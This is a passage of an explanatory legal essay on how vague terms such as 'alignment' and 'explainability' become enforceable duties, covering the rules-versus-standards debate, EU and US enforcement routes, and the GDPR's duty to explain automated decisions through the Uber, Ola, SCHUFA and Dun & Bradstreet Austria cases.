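# How vague legal terms such as "alignment" and "explainability" become enforceable obligations

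## Why laws use vague terms, and who gives them meaning

Technology laws often impose duties in general terms. A statute may require a company to keep "reasonable security", or to give people "meaningful information" about a computer's decision, without defining what is reasonable or meaningful. Regulators, standards bodies and courts define it later, sometimes decades later. Laws about artificial intelligence (AI) are adding similar terms. "Alignment" is the degree to which an AI system's behaviour and aims match what its developers or users intend. "Explainability" is the ability to give a person understandable reasons for a system's output.

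The European Union's AI Act of 2024 opens with recitals, paragraphs in which the legislators gave their reasons. In the European Commission's text, *Recital 110* lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks but does not define alignment. To decide whether a developer had broken a duty about alignment, a court would need to know which behaviour counts as misaligned, how much of it is too much, and what evidence is sufficient. Explainability raises similar problems, since a judge would have to decide who may demand an explanation and whether it must match what the computer did.

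### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish two ways of writing a command. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule: the legislature fixed its content before anyone got into a car, and a court needs only the reading from the camera. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Here the court works out the content afterwards, from the fog, the traffic and the school on the corner. Under Henry Hart and Albert Sacks's classic definition, reprinted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), applying a standard takes more than finding the facts. It also takes "a qualitative appraisal of those happenings". (A specification from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization is something else, a *technical standard*.)

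Both forms have predictable flaws. The limit of 50 punishes a driver who does 55 on an empty road at dawn, but permits 50 on ice. The duty to drive reasonably can get both cases right, but the driver has to guess beforehand what a judge will think, and judges may disagree.

Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, recast this old comparison in terms of costs. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argued that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. A government that writes a rule works out once, in advance, what the law should require. If it writes a standard instead, it leaves that work for later, and each person who wants to obey and each court has to repeat some of it.

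Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper therefore depends on how often it is applied. Suppose a rule on disposing of a solvent costs $500,000 to write, because officials must first study the chemistry, while a standard ("dispose of it safely") costs $50,000. Each time the law is applied, a business spends $100 looking up the rule or $1,000 on an adviser to interpret the standard. For *n* applications, the rule costs 500,000 + 100*n* dollars and the standard costs 50,000 + 1,000*n*, so the rule is cheaper only if it is applied more than 500 times.

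| Applications | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $502,000 | $70,000 |
| 500 | $550,000 | $550,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,500,000 | $10,050,000 |

An application is any occasion on which someone works out what the law requires, so a field with hardly any lawsuits can still have many applications. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, used dry cleaners as an example. Many small dry cleaners produce the same waste, so it is worth writing down the permitted methods in advance. It may not be worth doing this for a substance that almost nobody handles. He added that people obey rules better than standards because they can find out more easily what a rule requires. Under a standard, some people give up harmless activities out of caution, and others go ahead with harmful ones because they guess wrong about what the law requires.

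Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when the law is given its content, regardless of its wording. If everyone knows that judges will rely on a particular government study of dangerous chemicals, a ban on releasing "hazardous substances" already works much like a rule. A precedent also turns part of a standard into a rule for later cases, and a regulator's public statements do so more weakly. A vague duty can therefore become more like a rule over the years without any change to its text.

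Kaplow criticized waiting for courts to clarify a standard through precedent. In his view, everyone bears the standard's higher costs until a precedent is set, and the court that sets it has often learned only the facts of one dispute. The government could have commissioned a study at the start, based a rule on it, and changed the rule later if the study turned out to be wrong.

Kaplow's cost comparison points to rules for some AI duties and standards for others. Banks and employers use computers to make decisions about enormous numbers of people, so a duty to explain those decisions is a good candidate for a rule. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so on cost alone a duty about those models looks better as a standard. But with so few companies there will be few lawsuits, and courts will have few chances to decide what the standard requires. Kaplow's framework also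 fits some properties of AI systems less well. It assumes that officials can work out a rule's content if they spend enough on studying the problem, but for these properties nobody yet knows what a rule should require, however much officials spend.

### Why legislators choose vague words

Drafters consider more than cost when they use vague terms. Gluck and Bressman (2013) interviewed 137 staffers who draft legislation in the US Congress and asked why statutes end up ambiguous. 99% cited the need for consensus, 93% the complexity of the issue, 92% lack of time, 91% the wish to leave a decision to an agency, and 77% that drafters do not know the best answer. Respondents could agree with several reasons, so the figures show that all five are common, but not which one is usually decisive. They also come from US federal staff describing their own work in 2011 and 2012, well before anyone was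 drafting laws on AI models.

Vague terms help build consensus because, as *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes, each drafter can interpret a phrase with several possible meanings as they prefer and still support the bill. The disagreement remains after the vote and is left to whoever has to enforce the law.

Staffers were more selective about delegation than the 91% suggests. Nearly all told Gluck and Bressman that drafters expect agencies to fill in the details of implementation, but only 28% said the same of major policy questions. Delegation also depended on trust in the agency. One respondent recalled that drafters wrote a 2008 consumer products law in close detail because of problems at the agency that would apply it. A duty about alignment is hard to place in this division. It looks like a technical detail, but it requires someone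 to decide whose intentions a model should follow, which is a major policy question.

Fast-changing technology gives legislators a better reason to be vague. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compare a principle, "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with a rule requiring developers to train models by a specific method. ("Frontier" systems match or exceed the most capable existing ones.) The rule is easier to enforce, but it can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. They recommend that governments start mostly with principles, have regulators and outside parties closely monitor compliance, and move towards rules as knowledge grows.

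That advice rests on assumptions that Schuett and colleagues state explicitly, including that the risks are poorly understood and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed instructions. They accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions may prefer more rules. They also assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that diverge from the public interest. This creates a difficulty for their scheme, because without a capable supervisor, developers decide what a principle means, and they have the most to gain from a weak interpretation.

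California's law on frontier AI follows a similar plan. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may entrench policies that do not work and late action may leave society exposed. California responds by having companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, which officials then check. In November 2026, the state still had to decide, among other things, how detailed the companies' documents must be.

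*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) goes further and treats some legal uncertainty as useful. It argues that nobody can remove all uncertainty in advance, and that a reasonable amount makes engineers, companies and officials negotiate what an abstract requirement means in practice. Kaplow's objection still applies, because negotiation costs money and people might learn the same thing sooner from a study. A long wait is easier to defend if people are learning in the meantime, for example because researchers are developing a test, than if they are only waiting for a lawsuit.

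### The route from statute to judgment

A vague duty usually gets its meaning in stages, each of which binds different people. A legislature passes the statute, a regulator publishes guidance, and standards bodies or industry groups write technical standards and codes of practice. Complaints lead to investigations and settlements. Some disputes reach a judge, and eventually the legislature may amend the text. The order varies, and sometimes there is no new statute. *Law Proofing the Future* cites the legal scholar Urs Gasser's observation that courts, by default, adapt existing law to new technology.

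| Stage | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A regulation binds companies directly in every member state. A directive binds governments, which then pass national laws. | A federal or state statute binds those it covers. So do an agency's regulations, if the legislature gave the agency power to make them. |
| Guidance | Shows how the regulator reads the law. Does not bind courts. | Shows how the agency reads the law. Does not bind courts. |
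| Technical standards and codes | Voluntary, but following certain technical standards brings a legal benefit. | Voluntary unless a law adopts them. A court may treat them as evidence of reasonable conduct. |
| Complaints and settlements | A regulator's decision binds the company it addresses, which can appeal to a court. | A settlement order binds the company that agreed to it. Other companies read it as a warning. |
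| Judgments | The Court of Justice's reading of EU law binds courts in every member state. | An appeals court's reading binds the courts below it. The Supreme Court has the last word on federal law. |
| Amendment | The new text binds from the date it applies. | The new text binds from its effective date, and can override a court's reading of the old statute. |

Companies tend to follow guidance even though courts need not, because the regulator that wrote it also decides whom to investigate. But guidance is still a weak basis for an obligation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that a court could replace a threshold in the European Commission's guidelines on AI models with its own criteria, and contrasts this threshold with a numerical criterion that legislators wrote into the AI Act itself. Regulators may also disagree. *Mind The Gap* (2026) found no binding legal definition of "agentic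 AI", a label for systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The EU's data protection supervisor described it as involving several agents, while a New Zealand framework required only one.

In the United States, guidance and regulations lost some of their force in 2024, when the Supreme Court overturned the *Chevron* doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under *Chevron*, federal courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though an agency's view may still persuade them. The staffers who told Gluck and Bressman that they left gaps for agencies were working while *Chevron* still applied.

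The European Union relies more heavily on technical standards. According to the European Ombudsman, legislators have since 1985 limited many product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards organisations. Under the *presumption of conformity*, a company that follows a named technical standard is treated as obeying the law unless someone shows otherwise. Article 40 of the AI Act grants this presumption only to the extent that the standard covers the requirement in question.

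According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), a company that follows a technical standard is presumed to comply with the law only once the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, carries a reference to that standard. Publication by a standards body is not enough. The company still has to obey the law, but the burden of proof shifts, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the presumption in the same terms. An authority that suspects a breach must show that following the standard was not enough. A company may comply in some other way, but then it has to show that it complies.

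It is less certain how much meaning a technical standard can supply. The AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from certain systems, but *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specify what level is appropriate or how to justify one. European standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value, so according to the paper they will probably settle procedure and leave the rest to companies and enforcers. For example, a standard might prescribe how the maker of a skin-cancer scanner counts missed tumours without settling whether missing three in a hundred is acceptable. Standards are also harder to make specific when they cover many kinds of AI system. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), on the Act's "robustness" requirement, reports that the Commission's research service advised writing a small number of requirements that suit all kinds of AI system, with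 special provisions for particular sectors only where strictly necessary.

Courts then settle the questions of meaning that remain. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes law as becoming more complete as judges resolve real disputes and precedents accumulate. A settlement does less to clarify the law, because the company agreed to terms that a judge may never have tested against the statute. The American principle of fair notice also bars the state from punishing anyone under a law too unclear to follow.

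### Alignment, explainability and interpretability

People discussing AI law often conflate alignment and explainability with a third idea, *interpretability*, the ability to find out how a model works by studying its internal computation. The example of a bank that uses a model to decide on loans shows how much the three differ.

A bank provides explainability when it tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was too low for the sum she requested. The bank may have found this reason by feeding the model altered applications and seeing how its answer changed, without anyone looking inside the model.

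Interpretability matters first to engineers and inspectors. If the model is a scoring formula with six terms, they can read the arithmetic. But a large neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training, and researchers must try to trace which of them produced the refusal and how.

Alignment concerns whether the model does what it was meant to do. The bank wanted an estimate of who will repay, so if the model has learned to favour people who resemble past customers, it is misaligned, however clear the letters to applicants are. The problem is harder in systems that carry out long tasks on their own, because an inspector can observe their behaviour but has to infer their aims.

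A system can achieve one of these without the others. The reason in the bank's letter can satisfy the applicant and still be wrong about the computation. Engineers can understand a mechanism completely and find that it serves the wrong goal, and a model can do what its developer wants while nobody knows how. A legislature that requires systems to be "explainable" in the hope of making them aligned may therefore get many letters like the bank's without getting aligned systems.

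Alignment poses an extra difficulty because someone must first state the intention. Developers publish documents on how their models should behave, but these can be as vague as statutes. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* cites the principle "uphold fairness", for which OpenAI's guidance amounted to a few short scenarios. The paper proposes borrowing the methods judges use to interpret law.

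### Five questions for every case

Vague duties differ a good deal in subject and legal system, but the same five questions apply to each of them.

1. **Who supplied the meaning?** It may have been a court, a regulator or a standards body, or the companies that owe the duty.
2. **How long did it take?** The clock starts when the legislature adopts the text, and companies have to act in the meantime.
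3. **What proxy did the duty become?** A proxy is something checkable that officials examine in place of the thing the legislature cared about, as a speed reading stands in for danger.
4. **What must a company produce?** A letter to a customer, a test result and a published safety plan are very different burdens, and a company can produce some of them without changing its system.
5. **What does breach cost?** The answer may be a fine, damages or a lost contract, and sometimes it is nothing until a company breaks a settlement it has already signed.

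## The GDPR's duty to explain automated decisions: the text, the dispute and the guidance, 2016 to 2022

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, requires companies to give people "meaningful information" about some decisions that computers make about them. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. No article defines "meaningful", and scholars soon disagreed about whether the phrase created a right to an explanation. Regulators then published their own interpretations. A company that gets the requirement wrong can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

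### The articles and the recital

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as an automatic refusal of credit. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Three other articles require the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to inform people about such decisions.

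| Provision | When it applies | What the controller owes |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | The controller collects data from the person | "Meaningful information about the logic involved", and the decision's significance and "envisaged consequences" |
| Article 14(2)(g) | The controller gets the data from someone else | The same |
| Article 15(1)(h) | The person asks | The same |
| Article 22(3) | The controller relies on a contract or on consent | "Suitable measures", including at least human intervention and a chance to state a view and contest the decision |
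| Recital 71 | Accompanies Article 22 | The safeguards in Article 22(3), and "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" |

Only Recital 71 mentions an explanation of a decision, and recitals, unlike articles, are not legally binding. Courts use them to resolve ambiguities in the articles. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, cite the 1989 judgment *Casa Fleischhandels*, in which the Court of Justice held that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule".

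A court could still rely on Recital 71 to hold that the "suitable" measures required by Article 22(3) include an explanation, because the article lists only a minimum. Wachter and colleagues accepted that courts might one day do this. The GDPR leaves an unusual number of such questions open. Edwards and Veale (2017) write in *Slave to the Algorithm* that negotiators moved many points into the recitals because they could not agree to put them in the main text.

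The European Commission's original proposal of 2012 contained no right to an explanation. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed adding a right to "human assessment", and to an explanation of the decision that followed, to the binding article that became Article 22. The Council, which represents the member states, preferred to put the explanation in a recital, and the final text did so. Wachter and colleagues concluded that legislators had deliberately made it non-binding. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, called the history inconclusive. They pointed out that negotiators rejected many proposals and may have thought that other articles already covered explanations. Wachter and colleagues have the better argument on Article 22, because the Parliament's words moved from an article to a recital almost intact. But the move is little evidence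 of what "meaningful information" means in Articles 13 to 15.

Those articles followed a 1995 EU directive that entitled people to "knowledge of the logic involved" in automated processing of their data. Wachter and colleagues found that more than twenty years later, courts had hardly tested this right and countries still disagreed about what companies had to disclose. Kaplow's complaint about leaving a standard to the courts applies especially strongly here, because after two decades of uncertainty companies still had almost no precedents to guide them.

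### Does the GDPR contain a right to an explanation?

The dispute began with a short paper for computer scientists. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right for people to ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least describe how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. A loan applicant could then find out which features mattered most, and whether the model was less likely to recommend loans to members of a minority.

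Goodman and Flaxman's legal argument was weak. As Selbst and Powles recount, the first version of the paper relied on Recital 71, and a later version relied on Articles 13 and 14 instead. Goodman and Flaxman also took "such assessment" in the recital to mean the algorithm's assessment. In the Parliament's draft, those words referred to an assessment by a human, so the person would have received reasons for the human reviewer's decision. Articles 13 and 14 are binding and require information about a system's logic, but they do not refer to a decision the controller has already made. The paper barely used Article 15, which fits a refused applicant's request much better.

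Wachter and colleagues replied that the GDPR contains only a "right to be informed". They distinguished a general description of a system from the reasons for a specific decision. Before a decision, a credit-scoring company can tell an applicant what types of data it considers and what lenders do with the score. Afterwards, it can also tell her which of her own data it used and how much weight it gave each item. In their view, the company owes her only the general description, even if she asks after the decision.

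For Articles 13 and 14, they relied on timing. A company must give notice when it collects the data, or soon after if the data come from someone else. It has usually not made a decision by then, so it has no reasons to give. This is a good argument, especially about Article 13.

Article 15 is harder for Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's argument, because a person may request information at any time, including after a decision. They argued that its wording is identical to that of Articles 13 and 14, that "envisaged consequences" refers to the future, and that countries had mostly read the 1995 directive as covering only general information. They admitted that the wording alone could not settle the matter. Selbst and Powles objected that a conclusion based on when Articles 13 and 14 require information cannot simply be applied to Article 15, which has no such timing. They also noted that the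 evidence of how countries read the directive came from two countries, that the GDPR had replaced the directive, and that the word "meaningful" was new. Edwards and Veale added the small textual point that Recital 63, which accompanies Article 15, refers to the "consequences" of processing without the word "envisaged".

Wachter and colleagues also argued that a state should not fine a company for breaching a duty that nobody had clearly established beforehand, which is close to the American principle of fair notice. This is a reason for regulators to be cautious about early fines. It is a weaker reason for a court to refuse an applicant who wants only an explanation, because an order to explain does not punish the company for past conduct.

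Selbst and Powles argued that "meaningful" information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, presumably someone without technical training, and must let her use her other rights. She needs to understand a decision well enough to use any right to contest it, and to tell whether she has a claim for discrimination. They wanted courts to apply this test flexibly, without prescribing a method such as a list of the main factors, because a fixed method might rule out useful models that a company could explain another way.

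They also disputed the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. Most trained models are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output, so a complete description of such a model also explains every decision it makes. Suppose a lender gives an applicant 2 points for each €1,000 of monthly income, deducts 3 points for each missed payment and lends to anyone with at least 5 points. An applicant who earns €3,000 and has missed one payment gets 2 × 3 − 3 = 3 points, and the lender refuses her. With the formula, she can calculate her score and see that she would have got the loan without the missed payment, which she couldn't do if the lender told her only that it considers income and payment history.

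A general description of a system explains an individual decision only if it is detailed enough, and Selbst and Powles did not claim that the GDPR requires a complete description. Their argument therefore depends on how they define "meaningful". Article 22(3), which gives people the right to contest a decision, supports their definition, but no article expressly links that right to the duty to provide "meaningful information". Selbst and Powles also left open whether a company must write a separate explanation for each person.

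Both sides agreed that companies owe some information about the logic of these systems, but they disagreed about whether a refused applicant can demand enough of it to understand her refusal. On that question, Selbst and Powles had the stronger reading of Article 15, because a notice that gives an applicant nothing to act on is hard to call meaningful. In 2018, however, a lawyer could not have been sure that a court would agree. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), the sequel to *Slave to the Algorithm*, called the provisions a "strange mishmash" that different countries might read differently.

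### Would an explanation help?

Edwards and Veale doubted that the right would do much good even if it existed. They tested it on cases that had caused public anger about algorithms. American courts, for example, had used software to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend, and journalists reported that the software was racially biased. But the scores were officially only advice to a judge, so the decisions were not "solely" automated.

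Other cases fail the requirement of a significant effect. In 2013 the Harvard researcher Latanya Sweeney studied the adverts that appeared beside searches for people's names. On one website, names associated with black people were 25% more likely to bring up an advert suggesting an arrest record. It is hard to say that seeing an advert significantly affects one person, although the pattern may harm a whole group. Sweeney might have had a better claim to an explanation if the system had used data about race, which the GDPR gives special protection, but she might have needed that explanation to find out whether it did.

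Edwards and Veale also argued that people often want something other than an explanation. When Mario Costeja González took Google to court, he wanted the company to remove a link to an old newspaper notice about a debt he had long since repaid, and apparently had no interest in why the search engine ranked the page so highly. Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information but no practical remedy. They preferred measures that work on whole systems, such as impact assessments and reviews by regulators or campaign groups.

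Edwards and Veale took their examples mostly from advertising, search engines and criminal justice. Recital 71 uses the examples of online credit and recruitment, where the GDPR's text fits better and a person has more use for reasons. Edwards and Veale accepted that an explanation could help someone overturn a refusal of credit. Their criticism still shows that the duty could address little of the public's concern about algorithms.

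### The Working Party's guidelines

The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together Europe's data protection authorities, published the first official interpretation, *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), and revised it in February 2018. The guidelines were advisory, but the same authorities would also investigate complaints.

In its guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party interpreted Article 22(1) as a general prohibition rather than only a right to object. On this reading, a company needs one of the exceptions before it starts automating decisions, whereas a right to object would let it automate them until somebody complained.

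The authorities also addressed companies that might add a human to the process just to avoid the law. They compared two online loan applications. In the first, a person decides whether to lend after looking at a computer-generated profile. In the second, an algorithm decides and the system sends the answer automatically, with no "prior and meaningful assessment by a human". Only the second is a solely automated decision. In the October 2017 draft, which Selbst and Powles quote, human oversight had to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needed the authority and competence to change the decision, and had to consider the available data.

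This closed the easiest way around Article 22, but compliance is difficult to check. An investigator can read a job description to see whether a loan officer has the authority to overrule the computer, but it is harder to tell whether she really considers each case. If she overrules 1 recommendation in 500, she may be approving whatever appears on her screen, or the model may usually be right. The quoted test sets no minimum time per case and no expected rate of disagreement.

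On the content of an explanation, the draft was fairly concrete. In most cases, a company would have to disclose:

- the categories of data it used, and where they came from
- how it built any profile, including the statistics involved
- why the profile was relevant, and how it used the profile to reach a decision about the person

The draft put less value on a mathematical explanation of the algorithm, but said companies should add one where experts needed it to verify the system. The IAPP's *Why controllers are accountable for automatic decision making under the GDPR*, an article for privacy professionals, quotes the guidelines as asking for "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on in reaching the decision". Companies did not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. The article infers that a company must know its own criteria and, to that extent, cannot use a "black box".

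The draft was less clear about individual decisions. In one passage, the authorities read Article 15 as giving people only broad oversight of a system, with no right to have a particular decision explained, which supported Wachter and colleagues' position. Elsewhere they wrote that people can challenge a decision only if they "fully understand how it has been made and on what basis", which is almost exactly what Selbst and Powles argued. A lender who followed the first passage could send every applicant the same notice, while one who followed the second would have to work out how each decision had been made.

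### The UK regulator's six types of explanation

In the United Kingdom, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, went into far more detail. It published guidance in May 2020 with the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre for data science and AI (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI' guidance*). The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* describes six types of explanation. The last column of the table gives a hypothetical example of each, from a lender that has refused a loan.

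| Type | What it covers | Refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in plain language | "Your income was too low for the sum you requested" |
| Responsibility | Who develops and manages the system, and who can review a decision | Contact details for the review team |
| Data | What data the company used, and how | The application form and a record of past payments |
| Fairness | Steps to avoid bias, and whether the person was treated equitably | A comparison of approval rates between groups |
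| Safety and performance | Steps to make the system accurate, reliable and secure | The model's error rate on earlier loans |
| Impact | How the company considers and monitors effects on people and society | A study of what happens to refused applicants |

Each type of explanation can concern a process or an outcome. A process-based explanation shows that the company designed and ran the system responsibly, and an outcome-based one clarifies a particular result. The ICO therefore went further than the Working Party's draft towards giving people reasons for individual decisions. Its outcome-based rationale explanation should identify the features that significantly influenced a result and show how the reasoning takes account of the person's circumstances. The person could then challenge the decision, or change their behaviour to get a better result next time.

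The ICO also applied transparency duties where a human makes the final decision with a computer's help. It said the company should explain how the system's output informed the human's judgement. This would cover many cases that Edwards and Veale thought Article 22 missed, although only as guidance.

Companies did not have to give everyone all six types of explanation, and could choose among them according to the setting and the audience. The ICO told them to ask whether their explanation tools were "good enough" to give accurate information about a complex model, but it set no minimum standard. A company could document its procedures at length and still be unsure why its model had refused a particular applicant.

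The guidance had limited legal force. The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes it as good practice and not a statutory code. But Hubbard (2019), an ICO official, had said in *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters* that the work would inform the regulator's own assessments, so companies could expect investigators to ask similar questions. According to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*, the UK has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, while the original remains in force in the EU. The ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI* lists the 2020 guidance as under review following the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

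### What remained for the courts

By 2022 companies had reasonably firm advice that they should not rely on a token human reviewer and could usually keep their source code private. It was still uncertain whether a refused applicant could insist on individual reasons, because the European authorities had given inconsistent guidance and the more generous British guidance was not binding.

The GDPR also leaves unclear how much a company may withhold to protect trade secrets. Under Recital 63, the right of access should not harm trade secrets or intellectual property, but a company may not use this as a reason to refuse all information. Wachter and colleagues thought companies could use these interests to limit the right heavily. Selbst and Powles found it odd that Wachter and colleagues gave this recital so much weight after dismissing Recital 71. If a lender keeps the weights in its formula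 secret, an applicant may be unable to check the reason it gives her.

Another problem arises when a credit agency calculates a score and sells it to a bank, which then refuses a loan. Edwards and Veale had asked whether a model's output is a "decision" at all, since it is often only an estimate that someone else acts on. If only the bank decides, the agency can argue that Article 22 does not apply to it, while the bank may not know how the agency calculated the score. The applicant could then have a right to an explanation from a company that cannot give one. The Court of Justice did not rule on this arrangement until 2023.

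## How courts and regulators enforced the GDPR's duty to explain, 2023 to 2026

The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision. In February 2025 it ruled that a refused applicant has a right to an explanation of her own result. In the Netherlands, an appeal court ordered two ride-hailing companies in April 2023 to explain their algorithms to drivers, and the data protection authority fined one of them, Uber, almost €825 million in August 2026.

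### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola drivers

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and its competitor Ola. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"; Metikoš, 2023) describes the claimants as a group of London drivers backed by a union. They relied on Article 15 to ask how the companies' software matched drivers with passengers, set fares and estimated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. The court granted most of their requests.

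In one case, Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, Uber's messages to three of them gave no details of the alleged fraud, and Uber told all four that its decision was final. Uber argued that the decisions were not automated because a risk team in Kraków had investigated every fraud signal by hand. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, another summary of the case, reports that the judges found no proof that the team's work was much more than symbolic. The judges had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently.

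An outsider can hardly tell whether a human reviewer really considers each case, and the Working Party's guidelines had not solved this problem. The Amsterdam court expected the company to prove that its reviewers did. Under this approach, a company that wants to stay outside Article 22 needs records of its reviewers' work, ideally including cases in which they overruled the software.

The court also required more than a general description of the system, which Wachter and colleagues had thought sufficient. Metikoš reports that the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. A notice that Uber "considers trip data and customer feedback" would presumably fail this test, but a statement that cancelled trips counted about twice as much as detours might pass, even without the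 formula.

Uber and Ola objected that they would have to reveal trade secrets. Dutch law lets a company refuse a request if refusing is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others. The court held that a complete refusal was neither, because the companies could protect their secrets by disclosing only part of the information.

The drivers were less successful on the scope of the duty. Article 15 refers to the automated decisions described in Article 22 and requires companies to explain the logic "at least in those cases", which may leave room for others. The court accepted that the Dutch text could also cover partly automated decisions, but relied on the English and French texts to limit the duty to fully automated ones. Metikoš answered that the English and French texts are just as open to the broader reading, and that Austria's data protection authority had granted a request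 about a partly automated decision in 2020.

The dispute matters because many companies have a person make the final decision after an algorithm has done most of the assessment. Under the narrow reading, applicants to these companies have no right to an explanation under Article 15. Metikoš also noted that the draft AI Act would not help them, but legislators later added Article 86, which creates a right to explanation for some high-risk systems.

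In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not complied with the decision drivers had won against it in April, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The court ordered Uber to pay drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

### SCHUFA: when a score counts as a decision

Uber and Ola ran their own algorithms, so it was clear who had to explain them, but lending often involves two companies. SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, had supplied a negative assessment of a loan applicant, who then did not get the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA about the data behind the assessment. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

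The Court of Justice rejected this argument on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding and Others (Scoring)*. It held that an agency's automated calculation of the probability that a person will meet their payment commitments is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if another company "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. This summary follows the opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* by Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), a member of the Court who gave the judges independent advice before they decided.

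The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. Otherwise, the duty to explain would fall on the bank, which usually could not give an explanation, rather than on the agency, which could.

*SCHUFA* replaced one vague term with another by asking whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score. The banks in the German case clearly did, because they refused a loan almost every time an applicant had a low score. The Court set no percentage, so it is less clear whether a bank draws strongly on scores if it refuses 60% of low-scoring applicants after reviewing their other documents. A scoring agency may not know how much weight its clients give to its scores, yet its own legal duties now depend on that weight.

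Besides requiring agencies to explain themselves, the ruling limited when they can calculate scores. If a score is an automated decision, the agency can lawfully calculate it only under one of the exceptions in Article 22.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: a refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile operator had refused to give or extend a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman whom the Court calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

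CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order, saying that trade secrecy protected any further information. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company. D&B had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which did not let her understand how it had reached her score.

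That judgment became final, but D&B sent CK nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to act because it thought the company had already provided enough information. CK then sued in the Vienna Administrative Court. By this time there was also reason to doubt what D&B had told her, because the information she had received showed a very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

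To enforce the 2019 judgment, the Vienna court had to say exactly what D&B must hand over. It appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value D&B gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value, as when everyone between 30 and 39 receives the same number of points

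The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answers, so D&B would have to list scores it had calculated by the same method in the six months before and after hers. According to Richard de la Tour's account of the expert's report, the list had to cover at least 25 comparable cases without anonymising them, which would have exposed other people's data.

The Vienna court referred its questions to the Court of Justice in February 2022. The Court suspended the case until it had decided *SCHUFA*, and gave judgment on 27 February 2025. This was more than five years after CK had won in Austria and almost nine years after the EU adopted the GDPR.

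### What "meaningful information" came to mean

The judges started by comparing the GDPR's language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese texts use a word for "useful" information, the Romanian a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish something closer to "significant". The English and German words can mean both that the information is understandable and that it has some value. The Court combined all these meanings. It did the same with "logic", for which the Czech text uses a word for "procedure" and the Polish a word for "principles".

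Under the Court's test, a person can require a company to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach a particular result, such as a credit profile. The company must explain this concisely and intelligibly.

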